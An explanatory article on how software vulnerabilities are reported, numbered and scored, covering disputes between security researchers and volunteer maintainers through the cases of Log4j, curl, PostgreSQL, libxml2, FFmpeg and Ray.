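# Disputed vulnerability reports and conflict between security researchers and volunteer maintainers

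## How a software flaw is reported, numbered and published

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and reuse, usually for free. Companies and governments run a great deal of it, and much of it depends on a few maintainers, who review changes and publish releases, often unpaid and in their spare time. Security researchers search this code for flaws and report them to the maintainers. The two groups often argue about whether a finding is a security problem, who has to act on it and when the public may be told.

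One such report reached the volunteers behind Log4j at 07:51 UTC on 24 November 2021. Programmers build Log4j into Java applications to record what the applications do, and thousands of other software packages include it. Bloomberg's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw* quotes the opening of the email, from Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud-security team: "I want to report a security bug." Chen included a description, a pointer to the faulty code, a working demonstration and screenshots. Gary Gregory, one of the maintainers, had a full-time job at a software company and worked on Log4j without pay.

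The flaw was serious because an attacker could use it to make a machine download and run a program. Log4j searched the text it was recording for certain expressions and fetched data from the address inside any it found. An attacker only had to get such an expression into the log, for example by typing it into a web form.

### From the private message to the fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody break a security rule the software should enforce. Chen wrote in private because anyone who learns of a vulnerability before a fix exists can exploit it, while users can do little to protect themselves. For this reason, finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell those who can fix the flaw and wait to publish until a fix is out or a deadline has passed. This waiting period is called the embargo.

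curl is a tool and code library for moving data across networks. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by its creator Daniel Stenberg, describes in unusual detail how the project handled vulnerability reports. They came in through HackerOne, a commercial website for submitting them, where only the reporter and curl's seven-person security team could see them. The team usually answered within an hour. Several members then usually worked on triage, which meant reproducing the problem, judging whether it was real and ranking it. Triage took from hours to several days.

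Most reports ended there. In a little over six years the team had received almost 600 of them, and Stenberg counts about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities over the last five years or so. The two periods do not quite match, but roughly one report in seven was confirmed.

To sort reports, a team needs some idea of which attackers and attacks its software should withstand. A statement of this is called a threat model, and the long list of "Not security issues" in curl's disclosure policy serves as one. If an attacker can trick a user into running a specially written curl command, the team does not count that as a flaw in curl, since the same attacker could have had the user run a command that wipes the disk. If a malicious server can make curl crash and do nothing worse, the team will probably not count that either, because such a server could already stall the transfer or flood the user with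 data, and applications ought to survive a crash. The team makes no security promises about test code or experimental features that are off by default.

These rulings depend on a trust boundary, the line between inputs the software treats as safe and inputs it must check. For example, curl treats the command line as safe but must check the bytes it receives from a server. Log4j's boundary was in the wrong place because it handled text from strangers as though the application's own programmers had written it.

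Once the team has confirmed a flaw, it agrees on a severity with the reporter and writes a patch. An open-source project's code changes are public, so a fix can show an attentive attacker where the flaw is, a problem that closed-source projects largely avoid. In 2025 curl handled this in two ways, depending on severity. The team merged fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws openly but without mentioning security, so that the fixes got some testing before the next release, which was never more than 56 days away. It merged fixes for more severe flaws about 48 hours before the release. Only two of the eighty or so vulnerabilities were that severe. About a week before the release, the team also warned a mailing list for makers of open-source operating systems, which gave them time to prepare their own updates.

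curl has since dropped some of that routine. It now asks reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in its public issue tracker, and handles only high- and critical-severity ones privately. It has also ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid vulnerability reports with money from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty. Payments rose with the severity of the flaw.

Log4j's volunteers had a harder time keeping the flaw secret, and to some extent they did not try. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructed the sequence of events in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, judged an embargo impractical for such widely used software. The maintainers were discussing the repair in public by the end of November, and on 6 December they tagged a test version without a security notice.

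Three days later Chen wrote again. People were talking about the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, where a security company had posted a screenshot of an exploit. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to guess that somebody had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not verify this. The maintainers brought the release forward and shipped it on 10 December.

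### The number and the score

Two documents normally come out with the fix. One is the security advisory, in which the project describes the vulnerability and lists the versions it affects and the version that fixes it. Stenberg's team also identifies the exact code change that introduced the flaw and credits whoever found it.

The other is a record in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which MITRE, an American non-profit, runs with US government money. Each record has an identifier made of a year and a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the Log4j flaw. The catalogue was originally meant only to help people, such as those at two companies, a newspaper and a government office, check whether they were writing about the same flaw.

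MITRE shares the job of assigning identifiers with organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA may be a software company, an open-source project, a research firm, a national response team or a bug-bounty operator. Each works within a stated scope, and the one whose scope best fits a flaw, often the maker of the software, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. Both curl and Apache are CNAs and number the flaws in their own software.

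Many small projects are not CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), so another organisation has to assign identifiers for flaws in their software. Neither libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML data, nor GNOME, the desktop project that hosts it, is a CNA. The CVE Program's rules recommend but do not require that the assigning organisation make a reasonable, good-faith effort to notify the software's maker. CNAs of last resort, which take the cases nobody else covers, may skip this step when they are short of resources. A maintainer can therefore first learn of a CVE record about their own software after it has become public.

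The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, the assigner has to infer a threat model where a project has not written one, and may infer a stricter one than the maintainers intended. The rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists. Maintainers who disagree can contest the record through a formal procedure, but a record marked DISPUTED stays in force with a note of the disagreement, and only one marked REJECTED counts as withdrawn.

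Many records are also given a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as how difficult the attack is and whether the attacker needs an account on the machine, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, gave the Log4j flaw a 10.0. An attack took little skill, required no privileges and worked without a user clicking anything.

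The curl project calls CVSS "a broken system" in its policy and does not assign scores. Its team instead rates each flaw's severity at one of four levels, from low to critical, and finds even that choice hard. Other organisations score curl's flaws anyway, so the scores users see come from outside the project.

### What a published record sets off

A CVE record has practical effects that the advisory does not, because software can process it. Every record must name at least one affected product. In its simplest form, a vulnerability scanner compares the products named in CVE records with a list of the programs and versions installed on an organisation's machines, and raises an alert when it finds a match. It does not normally check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in that particular installation, and it has no way to obtain the maintainer's opinion.

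Deadlines then attach to the alert. The clearest current example comes from the US government, where CISA (2026), the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, issued a directive on 10 June that tells federal agencies how fast to patch. As Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains, the urgency depends on four things:

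- whether outsiders can reach the machine,
- whether the flaw's CVE identifier is on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited,
- whether an attacker can automate the whole attack,
- whether success gives partial or total control.

Agencies have from 3 to 60 days to repair a flaw, though some flaws may wait for the next major upgrade. If all four answers point to the worst case, the agency has three days and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timetable, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

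CISA's directive explicitly defers low-risk CVE records rather than treating every record as an emergency, but its four questions do not cover the maintainer's opinion of the flaw. Government contractors may be held to the same deadlines by their contracts, and CISA urges everyone else to adopt similar practices. Many companies already have a cruder rule, under which any finding above a certain CVSS score must disappear from the scan within a fixed number of days. An engineer facing such a deadline has good reason to press for an update or a withdrawn record, and it is often the maintainer who is pressed.

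No single party is responsible for the last step, in which users install the fix, and it can take more work than all the others combined. On 17 December 2021 CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with Log4j. One cabinet department reported 33,000 hours of work on it, roughly sixteen years for one person working full-time. Much of the effort went into finding Log4j. It has no customer list, as the Cyber Safety Review Board points out, and no register of the products that contain it, so organisations had to search their own systems and question their suppliers. Meanwhile, researchers examining the same code reported further vulnerabilities, and by 28 December Log4j had four more CVE identifiers and users had three more releases to install. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

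### Customs made for vendors

Most of this process follows customs that grew out of dealings between researchers and software companies. In 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet, the Pentagon's research agency had the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) set up at Carnegie Mellon University. The center came to take reports of flaws from researchers and work on them privately with the manufacturers.

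Researchers complained that vendors learned of flaws and did nothing about them. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anybody could publish a vulnerability whether or not the vendor had responded. Releasing the details to everybody at once is called full disclosure. Its defenders accepted that attackers would read the list too. They argued that some attackers probably knew already, that administrators could at least take precautions, and that only public embarrassment would make a company release a patch if it preferred to ignore the report.

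The CVE catalogue followed in 1999 and gave all these publications a common set of names for flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy", and the industry adopted the phrase "responsible disclosure" for the private alternative. "Coordinated disclosure" eventually replaced "responsible disclosure", because researchers disliked the implication that full disclosure was irresponsible.

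Publication deadlines made private reporting tolerable to researchers. CERT/CC typically publishes 45 days after its first attempt to reach an unresponsive vendor. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, allows 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent finders, allows 120. The deadline may be only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

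The threat of publication works on a company because its customers will ask why there is no patch and may leave, and bad headlines can damage its reputation. The company can also respond, because it has engineers it can take off other work and a way to distribute the update. A researcher who sets a 90-day deadline assumes all of this, usually without thinking about it.

Very little of this applies to libxml2. Its original author released it under the MIT licence, which supplies the code "as is" and disclaims all warranty, so users have paid nothing and have no contract under which to demand a repair. Apple, Google and Microsoft all ship it. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, found that the project appeared to have received about $11,000 in total sponsorship, including a single $10,000 donation from Google. Nick Wellnhofer, the maintainer at the time, had for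 some years funded the work partly through bug bounties from Google's Chrome browser programme. He temporarily gave up the post when that income dwindled (Wellnhofer, 2021, *Stepping down*).

On 7 May 2025 a researcher at a security company filed three reports with libxml2. One of them asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date, which are ordinary requests to make of a vendor's security department. But libxml2 had no authority to issue the number, and its only maintainer, Wellnhofer, was already spending several unpaid hours a week on security reports. The next day he announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug, making them public from the start and leaving them to be fixed when somebody had time. He also added a notice to the project's readme file, reproduced by OSnews, that described the software as "written by hobbyists, maintained by a single volunteer" and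 advised against using it on untrusted data. Other volunteer developers have since taken over the project. They review reports as best they can and ask users not to press them to fix a CVE, according to Chavero and Lane in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*.

Some volunteer projects are better prepared. Apache had a security address, an established release process and CNA status, and it released a fix for Log4j sixteen days after Chen's email. The seven people at curl answered faster than many companies do. But these projects also give their code to strangers they cannot list or notify individually, and they earn nothing more when those strangers are satisfied. A deadline puts pressure on them even though they have no commercial reason to meet it, while a company under the same pressure can at least hire someone. In the same May 2025 announcement, Wellnhofer stepped down from libxslt,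 a companion library to libxml2, and said it was unlikely that anyone would ever maintain it again.

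## Why maintainers object to many vulnerability reports

Volunteer maintainers have two complaints about security reports, which they often make together. One is that outsiders can add a false vulnerability to the CVE catalogue without asking the project, and everyone who uses the software then has to deal with it. The other is that rich companies send volunteers many reports of flaws and leave them to write the fixes. A remedy for one complaint may not address the other. For example, a project that gains control of its own CVE records still needs somebody to write its patches.

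### False records and the work they cause

On 25 August 2023, Samuel Henrique wrote to curl's mailing list about CVE-2020-19909, a new CVE record for curl that the project's website did not mention. Stenberg had never heard of the record, but he recognised the bug. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), he traces it to a report that Jason Lee filed through HackerOne on 27 July 2019.

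The bug was in curl's retry-delay option, which sets how many seconds curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. curl multiplied this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If the result was too big for the space reserved for it, the computer dropped the excess, leaving a much smaller number. A user who asked for a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, about 585 million years, got 384 milliseconds. (Stenberg wrote 384 seconds, and a commenter corrected him.) On Windows, where the reserved space was smaller, any delay over about 25 days triggered the bug.

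Stenberg told Lee in 2019 that this was a bug but not a security problem. He closed the report and fixed the bug in curl 7.66.0, released that September. To exploit the bug, an attacker would have had to choose the options on somebody else's command line, which curl's team treats as safe input. The attack would only have made curl retry too soon.

Almost four years after the fix, somebody had the bug published as a vulnerability, and Stenberg could not find out who. The year in a CVE identifier can be the year somebody reserved the number, so the filer may have held it since 2020. The description was one sentence long. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave the bug a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

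Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record and the NVD to rescore it, and published both answers in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023). MITRE refused. Its assignment team saw "a valid weakness (integer overflow) that can lead to a valid security impact", because curl might retry far more often than the user had asked and so overload a server. But MITRE did not identify an attacker who could use the flaw to cause that overload. Stenberg replied that making several transfers at once is not an attack, since browsers do the same when they visit a website.

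Some readers defended the record because C leaves the result of this kind of overflow undefined, so in principle a compiler could produce a program that does anything. Stenberg answered that anyone could test what happened in practice, and that the bug was harmless on every platform.

The NVD was more flexible and offered to change five of the eight answers behind the score. Its analysts explained that the record had contained very little information, and that in such cases "the NVD policy is to represent the worst-case scenario", to avoid understating a danger. The original answers described a stranger who could attack over the network without an account, read and alter everything, and shut the system down. The new ones described someone who already had an account on the machine and could cause a limited disruption, which brought the score down to 3.3. As evidence, the analysts linked to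 Reddit discussions in which, as far as Stenberg knew, none of curl's core developers had taken part.

Under the NVD's rule, the less a filer writes, the higher the score is likely to be, and maintainers have to supply the missing facts, if they even know that the record exists. Other databases copy the score, and Stenberg found numerous sites repeating the 9.8. Ubuntu marked its own curl packages as not affected, while Amazon's Linux distribution rated the flaw 4.0, according to a comment under his post. Somebody at each of these organisations had to spend time on a bug that had been gone since 2019.

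PostgreSQL, a widely used database, had the same problem in the same week. OSV's *CVE-2020-21469* (2023), an entry in an open vulnerability database, dates the record to 22 August 2023. Its unnamed filer had claimed that attackers could disable PostgreSQL 12.2 by repeatedly sending it SIGHUP, a signal that makes it reload its settings. In PostgreSQL's *CVE-2020-21469 is not a security vulnerability* (2023), the project's security team complained that nobody had told it about the filing. The team explained that only a database superuser, someone given permission by a superuser, or someone with a privileged account on the machine could send the signal. Most of these people could shut the database down anyway.

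Other companies had already started work. At Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, Sampaio (2023) opened a ticket, *CVE-2020-21469 postgresql*, with six more attached. The main ticket was still marked "new" two years later. Command Prompt, a firm that supports PostgreSQL users, sent its clients a *Courtesy Notification* saying that the alarm was false. The CVE record was still in force in March 2026, with a note that the vendor disputes it.

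A third case, from November 2025, is less one-sided. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, had assigned three CVE identifiers to dnsmasq, which looks up internet names for small networks, and four to Kamailio, which routes internet telephone calls. People on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, questioned the records. Olle Johansson of the Kamailio project first learned of the four Kamailio identifiers from an email to that list, and he told the list that they made no sense to him (Johansson, 2025, *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*).

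Someone had tried to warn Kamailio, but the maintainers had no way to tell the warning from an attack on themselves. A message reached the project's security address, and a core developer took it for spam. It was vague, did not mention Kamailio by name and came from a server with no visible connection to VulDB. The developer advised colleagues not to click on the links. The report was on a document-sharing site that Johansson did not trust. He could not download the configuration files that were supposed to trigger the flaws, and the error message was in a language he could not read.

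Art Manion, another participant, asked VulDB to mark the three dnsmasq records DISPUTED. VulDB went further and rejected them, which Manion reported a day after telling the list about his request. So a CNA can undo a mistake quickly, at least when someone with standing asks. Johansson still thought VulDB had not properly investigated the issue. He blamed bug bounties and the wish to "file a CVE for your CV" for the number of ordinary bugs reported as vulnerabilities, and pointed out that everyone downstream then spends time finding out that they can ignore these reports.

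Sampaio (2025), the Red Hat employee who had opened the PostgreSQL ticket, argued in the same thread that disputes are a poor remedy because many stay open forever and most people who use CVE records cannot tell how seriously to take them. He proposed a lower grade of identifier for problems that are worth knowing about but are not vulnerabilities. An entry could move up or down as the evidence changed, without anyone having to publish a full record and then dispute it. Johansson agreed that records need room for differing opinions, but added that some vendors dispute them only to protect their brands.

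None of this shows how common false records are. A HAProxy developer, commenting under Stenberg's first post, guessed that between a quarter and a third of CVE records really concern security, but gave no count. The three cases show that a false record can enter the catalogue with little checking, and that removing it may depend on who assigned it.

Several people told Stenberg (2023) that the only effective defence against false records was for curl to become a CNA itself. Freire, a chief architect at Red Hat, gave other projects the same advice after the dnsmasq argument and offered to help them. curl did become a CNA, but Stenberg had pointed out at the time that the role would add administration and take hours the team could have spent on the software. In a project with one maintainer, that person would have to do this extra work unpaid.

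### Correct reports and unpaid repairs

Nick Wellnhofer's objection in May 2025 was partly about validity. One of the three reports libxml2 had just received concerned a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an invalid memory address and usually crashes. Brockmeier writes that Wellnhofer had fixed about a hundred similar bugs and did not consider them critical to security. But his main argument was about time and money, and it would also have applied to reports of more serious bugs.

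*libxml2 Maintainer Ends Embargoed Vulnerability Reports, Citing Unsustainable Burden* (Gooding, 2025) quotes Wellnhofer's announcement of the new policy. "There will be no deadlines," he wrote. He expected the policy to make some users nervous and hoped that it would lead them to contribute more. He called most of the secrecy around security issues "just theater". In his view, big technology companies used the official lists of good security practice to "guilt trip OSS maintainers and make them work for free".

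He had tried to get help through the industry's own channels. His one-man company had recently applied to join the Open Source Security Foundation, a group that publishes such lists, but he would first have had to join the Linux Foundation for at least $10,000 a year. That was as much as the largest donation libxml2 had ever received. Its regular income was far smaller. In *libxml2 author overwhelmed with security requests* (2025), Álvaro Herrera, a PostgreSQL developer, found $50 a month from Airbnb in the project's public accounts.

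Wellnhofer was particularly bitter about Google's Project Zero, which he called "the best white-hat security researchers money can buy" and accused of hounding volunteers. A company that can afford such a team can also afford to fix the bugs it finds. But Wellnhofer wanted more than Google's money. He thought libxml2 had never been good enough for browsers and operating systems, yet Apple had built it into all of its systems, and Google and Microsoft had followed. He wrote that he was "not playing part in this game anymore", and he wanted the three companies to replace libxml2, write something of their own or help to improve it.

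Brockmeier thinks this understates the project's responsibility. In the early 2000s its original author, Daniel Veillard, encouraged others to adopt the library. The project's website advertised the tests the library had passed and promised attention to bugs "in a timely fashion". Companies that believed these claims were not being reckless. But Brockmeier agrees with Wellnhofer that they did little to look after the library afterward.

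Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to GNOME, raised the most serious objection. He warned that attackers would exploit many of these bugs if the project published them immediately. He agreed that wealthy companies ought to supply maintainers, and accepted that if they did not, flaws would become public at their deadlines, even if unfixed. He and Wellnhofer largely agreed on who should do the work, but disagreed on whether users should bear the risk until somebody did it.

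Other developers took Wellnhofer's side. Ariadne Conill argued that maintainers lack the "psychological safety" to refuse corporate requests because they cannot tell how much a refusal will harm the project. Mike Hoye drafted a file of maintenance terms that any project could add to its code. The terms rule out promises about response times or disclosure schedules, on the principle that "access to code is no promise of access to people". Hoye wanted maintainers to have their refusal in writing before someone from a large company demanded their immediate attention.

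Researchers kept setting publication deadlines for flaws in libxslt after Wellnhofer stopped maintaining it. They reported two flaws with publication dates of 9 and 13 July 2025, and later a third with a date of 9 August, according to *Security issues in libxslt*, an appeal for help on GNOME's forum. For a time nobody was responsible for fixing them, but a volunteer eventually took over libxslt.

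Wellnhofer then resigned from libxml2 too, promising in *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer* only to fix regressions in the latest release series until the end of 2025. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reproduces a notice from the code repository that declared the project unmaintained, with known security issues. Hackaday's *libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* (2025) reports that two new developers had stepped in by late December.

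The new team reversed part of Wellnhofer's policy. Researchers can again report a flaw confidentially, according to the terms in GNOME's *libxml2* repository, but the team still sets itself no deadlines and tells users who need a fix to send a patch. Security work has continued under this policy. Version 2.15.4, dated 1 September 2026, listed six security fixes, and Bonaccorso (2026) noted in *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4* that some of the flaws had since received CVE identifiers.

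### FFmpeg and Google

FFmpeg decodes and converts video, and Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player all use it. Volunteers write nearly all of its code. Their quarrel with Google in autumn 2025 followed years of cooperation. From early 2012, Google's engineers fuzzed FFmpeg, feeding it large numbers of malformed files to see which ones made it fail. Google (2014) described several dozen rounds of fuzzing over two years, most of which produced fewer crashes than the round before. Michael Niedermayer, the maintainer, submitted the first fix.

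By August 2025 Niedermayer was asking for help. In *fuzzer and security issues* (2025), he counted 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated fuzzing service, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. Several already had fixes. FFmpeg also received fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep, a bug-finding system built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, but much of the load came from conventional fuzzing. He said the continuous stream of security issues was one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was late.

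Google had also just announced a change to how it disclosed its findings. In July, Willis (2025) set out a trial policy for Project Zero under which Google would publicly list each report within about a week of sending it. The entry would give the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expired, but no technical details. The policy also covered Big Sleep's reports. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), most of Big Sleep's reports on FFmpeg were of low or medium severity, and Google sent no patches with them.

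One of Google's AI bug reports concerned FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format that the games company LucasArts had used. FFmpeg's developers fixed the bug, and at the end of October they said on X that the patch was for the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. They called the finding "CVE slop". *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) quotes a post in which they asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to search hobby code with AI and then expect volunteers to fix what it finds.

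Willis had made Google's case before the quarrel, arguing that a fix protects nobody until it reaches the device, and that a repair in a shared component often takes a long time to reach the products built on it. Early notice lets the makers of those products know that something is coming. Willis conceded that this could mean "unwelcome noise and attention" for vendors whose code nobody else builds on, but considered them a minority and preferred one rule for all. According to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software-security company, also defended publication as a public good, even if it burdens maintainers for a while.

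By this reasoning, FFmpeg is a good candidate for early notice because so many products contain it. But an argument about when people should learn of a flaw does not justify leaving the repair to volunteers when the company that found the flaw also uses the software. Google has kept the policy, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page still listed new reports in November 2026.

### If every report were true

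If every report were accurate, most complaints about validity would disappear, including those about all the work Stenberg and the PostgreSQL team had to do in August 2023. A few would remain, because a CVE record can be correct about a library but irrelevant to a product that contains it. A developer who commented under Stenberg's post had worked on a project that bundled many outside libraries. Over four years, its users opened about fifty issues demanding fixes for CVE records in those libraries, and by the developer's count, none of the vulnerabilities was exploitable in the product.

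The complaint about labour would be stronger if the reports were accurate, because a team can close a false report after triage, but a true one also needs a patch, tests, a release and an advisory. The Smush bug was real enough for FFmpeg to fix, so "slop" was the wrong word for it, but who should have written the patch is still an open question.

The best reply to objections about validity is that people other than the maintainer must be able to file reports. Vendors would otherwise hide embarrassing flaws, as another commenter told Stenberg, and abandoned software has no maintainer to ask. An administrator with hundreds of components needs a central list because they cannot read the change history of each one. Mill, in *Everything People Don't Get About CVEs*, grants that Stenberg had valid complaints, but argues that developers misunderstand how security staff rate and use the records.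 These are good reasons to let outsiders file, but much weaker reasons to assign a severity score of 9.8 based on one sentence, or to keep a record after the people who know the code have explained the mistake.

The best reply to the complaint about labour is that the researcher did not create the flaw, and used skill and money to find it at no charge to the project. If Google stopped looking, others with similar tools could still find the same bugs and tell nobody. The age of the game does little to reduce the risk, because an attacker chooses the format of a malicious file, and any copy of FFmpeg that includes the Smush decoder may use it to process that file. The maintainers are also free to refuse the work, since the licence includes no warranty.

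Maintainers are formally free to refuse, but the public deadline still applies and users are left with alerts they cannot clear. Those users tend to write to the maintainer, which is why Hoye wanted the terms settled beforehand. The labour argument concerns who should pay for repairs, and gives little reason to want fewer true reports. Google could address most of this objection by sending a patch with each finding and providing an engineer to help review it.

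## Why researchers want flaws on the public record

Even if Google had sent FFmpeg a finished patch with every finding, people running older copies would still have had to learn that they needed it. Fixing a flaw without disclosing it can even help attackers more than users, who see only another release. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who developed a way to spot security patches that maintainers had released silently, and attackers could presumably do the same.

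Researchers also doubt that a project can judge its own mistakes fairly. The people who decide whether a report describes a vulnerability often wrote the faulty code themselves, and if they accept the report, they have to fix the code and publish a notice. A company may resist doing so to protect its reputation, and a volunteer may not have time.

Even a conscientious maintainer works from a threat model, which assumes that people run the software in a certain way. Open-source projects can do little to check that assumption, because they do not know who all their users are.

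### Reports that never got a CVE

Ayala and colleagues tried to find out how vulnerability reports get lost. They collected 3,798 security advisories reviewed by GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects. They also collected 4,033 published bug-bounty reports about projects on GitHub. Of these, 3,133 came from huntr, which pays people who report flaws in open-source code, and 900 came from HackerOne.

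Once GitHub's staff have reviewed an advisory, a service called Dependabot alerts the developers of projects that depend on the affected package. GitHub gets most advisories from the NVD, which lists flaws by CVE identifier, so a bug-bounty report without an identifier is unlikely to produce an alert. The researchers looked at about 250 advisories that mentioned huntr and found none from huntr that lacked a CVE. Their own collection for the same five months included 85 reports without a CVE.

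They also describe a critical flaw in dompdf, a library that turns web pages into PDF files. Its details had been public since October 2021, but two years later nobody had published the record for its reserved identifier, CVE-2021-3902. The flaw was therefore missing from both the NVD and GitHub's advisories. Of the 100 most popular projects the researchers found using dompdf, 61 did not support version 2.0, which contained the fix. An attacker could not necessarily reach the flaw in all 61, but GitHub had not alerted any of their developers. In this case the delay was apparently not the maintainers' fault. MITRE told the researchers that 27 of the 47 missing records they had asked about were waiting for the responsible CNAs to publish them.

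The study's most striking figure does concern maintainers. Two of the researchers read 250 bug-bounty reports without CVEs and sorted them by the reason the maintainer had given:

| What the maintainer wrote about the missing CVE | Reports | Valid reason, according to the study? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 175 | No |
| A fix was out, or the attack was no longer possible | 51 | No |
| The flaw posed little threat | 24 | Yes |

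Adding the first two rows gives 226 reports, or 90.4%, without what Ayala and colleagues consider a valid reason for lacking a CVE.

Maintainers would object to this sum, because someone who gave no reason may still have had a good one. Some of the 175 may have decided, without writing it down, that the flaw was harmless or broke no rule their software was meant to enforce. Others may have ignored the question. In 33 of the 250 reports, somebody asked for a CVE and got no answer, which is discourteous but isn't evidence about the flaw. The categories are based on what people wrote under each report, and do not establish that every flaw met the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

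The 51 reports in the second row are better evidence. A fix protects only the people who install it, and the CVE Program recommends assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists. One maintainer wrote that they did not "deem it necessary to push out a CVE" to tell users about a new version. But this group is also mixed. It includes a reply that the attack demonstration was too complicated, which is closer to a judgement about the danger.

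The researchers may also have been too generous with the last row. Their example of a flaw that "poses little threat" comes from a maintainer who wanted it rated medium instead of high, and medium-severity flaws routinely get CVEs.

So about a fifth of the reports lacked a CVE for a reason that is not usually valid under the rules, and another 70% lacked one for reasons nobody recorded. This finding is less dramatic than the 90% figure, but it still supports the researchers' complaint, because an outsider cannot tell a considered refusal from neglect.

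The same two researchers examined 250 GitHub advisories without CVEs and found no valid reason for the missing CVE in 172 of them. The missing CVEs mainly affect people who rely on other databases, because GitHub sends alerts for advisories it has reviewed whether or not they have a CVE.

A survey in the same study suggests why maintainers might avoid CVEs. Ayala and colleagues had noticed that reports with CVEs took longer to resolve, and 46 of the 49 maintainers who replied recognised the pattern. Nineteen thought these flaws were more complex or severe, 17 mentioned the more formal process, and 16 mentioned public scrutiny or a shortage of resources. One described "the anxiety of knowing a larger swath of the public" would examine the code. These burdens are greater for someone working alone, and they mean that a missing CVE may reflect the maintainer's workload more than the danger to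 users.

### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Researchers have a much clearer example of harm in Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI and other computing work across a cluster of machines. The company Anyscale develops Ray and sells a hosted version. Users submit work through Ray's dashboard and its Jobs API, an interface for other programs, and Ray runs whatever code they send. In 2023 the open-source version did not check who had sent the code, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run commands on the cluster.

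The security firm Bishop Fox reported flaws in Ray to Anyscale in August 2023, and another firm, Protect AI, had already reported two of them, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. One of the flaws, a missing check, received its own CVE record that November, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). CISA has since added a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 to the record.

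Two days after the record appeared, Anyscale responded in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the five reported flaws, but it did not consider the fifth, the missing check, a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray is meant to run other people's code. Anyscale put the trust boundary outside the cluster and told users to keep untrusted machines, including the whole public internet, from reaching the cluster. Anyone inside the boundary could already run any code they liked, so the flaw gave them no new ability. curl's team makes a similar argument about attackers who can choose what a user types on the command line.

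Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held back because it feared users would trust it too much and neglect to isolate their clusters. But it conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add the feature in a future release.

The CVE record is marked DISPUTED and notes Anyscale's position. The mark does not mean that the CVE Program agrees with the developer, but it can affect who hears about a flaw. Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, claimed that many scanners ignore disputed records and that OSV, Google's vulnerability database, did not contain this one. Oligo did not report testing any scanners, and it had a commercial interest in the claim because it sells software that monitors programs as they run. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the flaw as disputed.

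By then, attackers had found the open dashboards and were using Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency, in a campaign Oligo called ShadowRay. The victims included medical companies and universities. Some of the machines held database passwords, private keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payments company Stripe. The first mining program Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, but an internet address connected with it had been active since 5 September 2023. The attacks may therefore have begun almost three months before the CVE record existed.

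It is unclear how many machines the attackers took over. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March. They may have counted different things. Oligo also wrote of hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, and an internet scan may detect only one machine per cluster.

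In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, the developer, Anyscale, described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and offered a program to check for open network ports, which might let outsiders in. It warned that a clean result was no guarantee.

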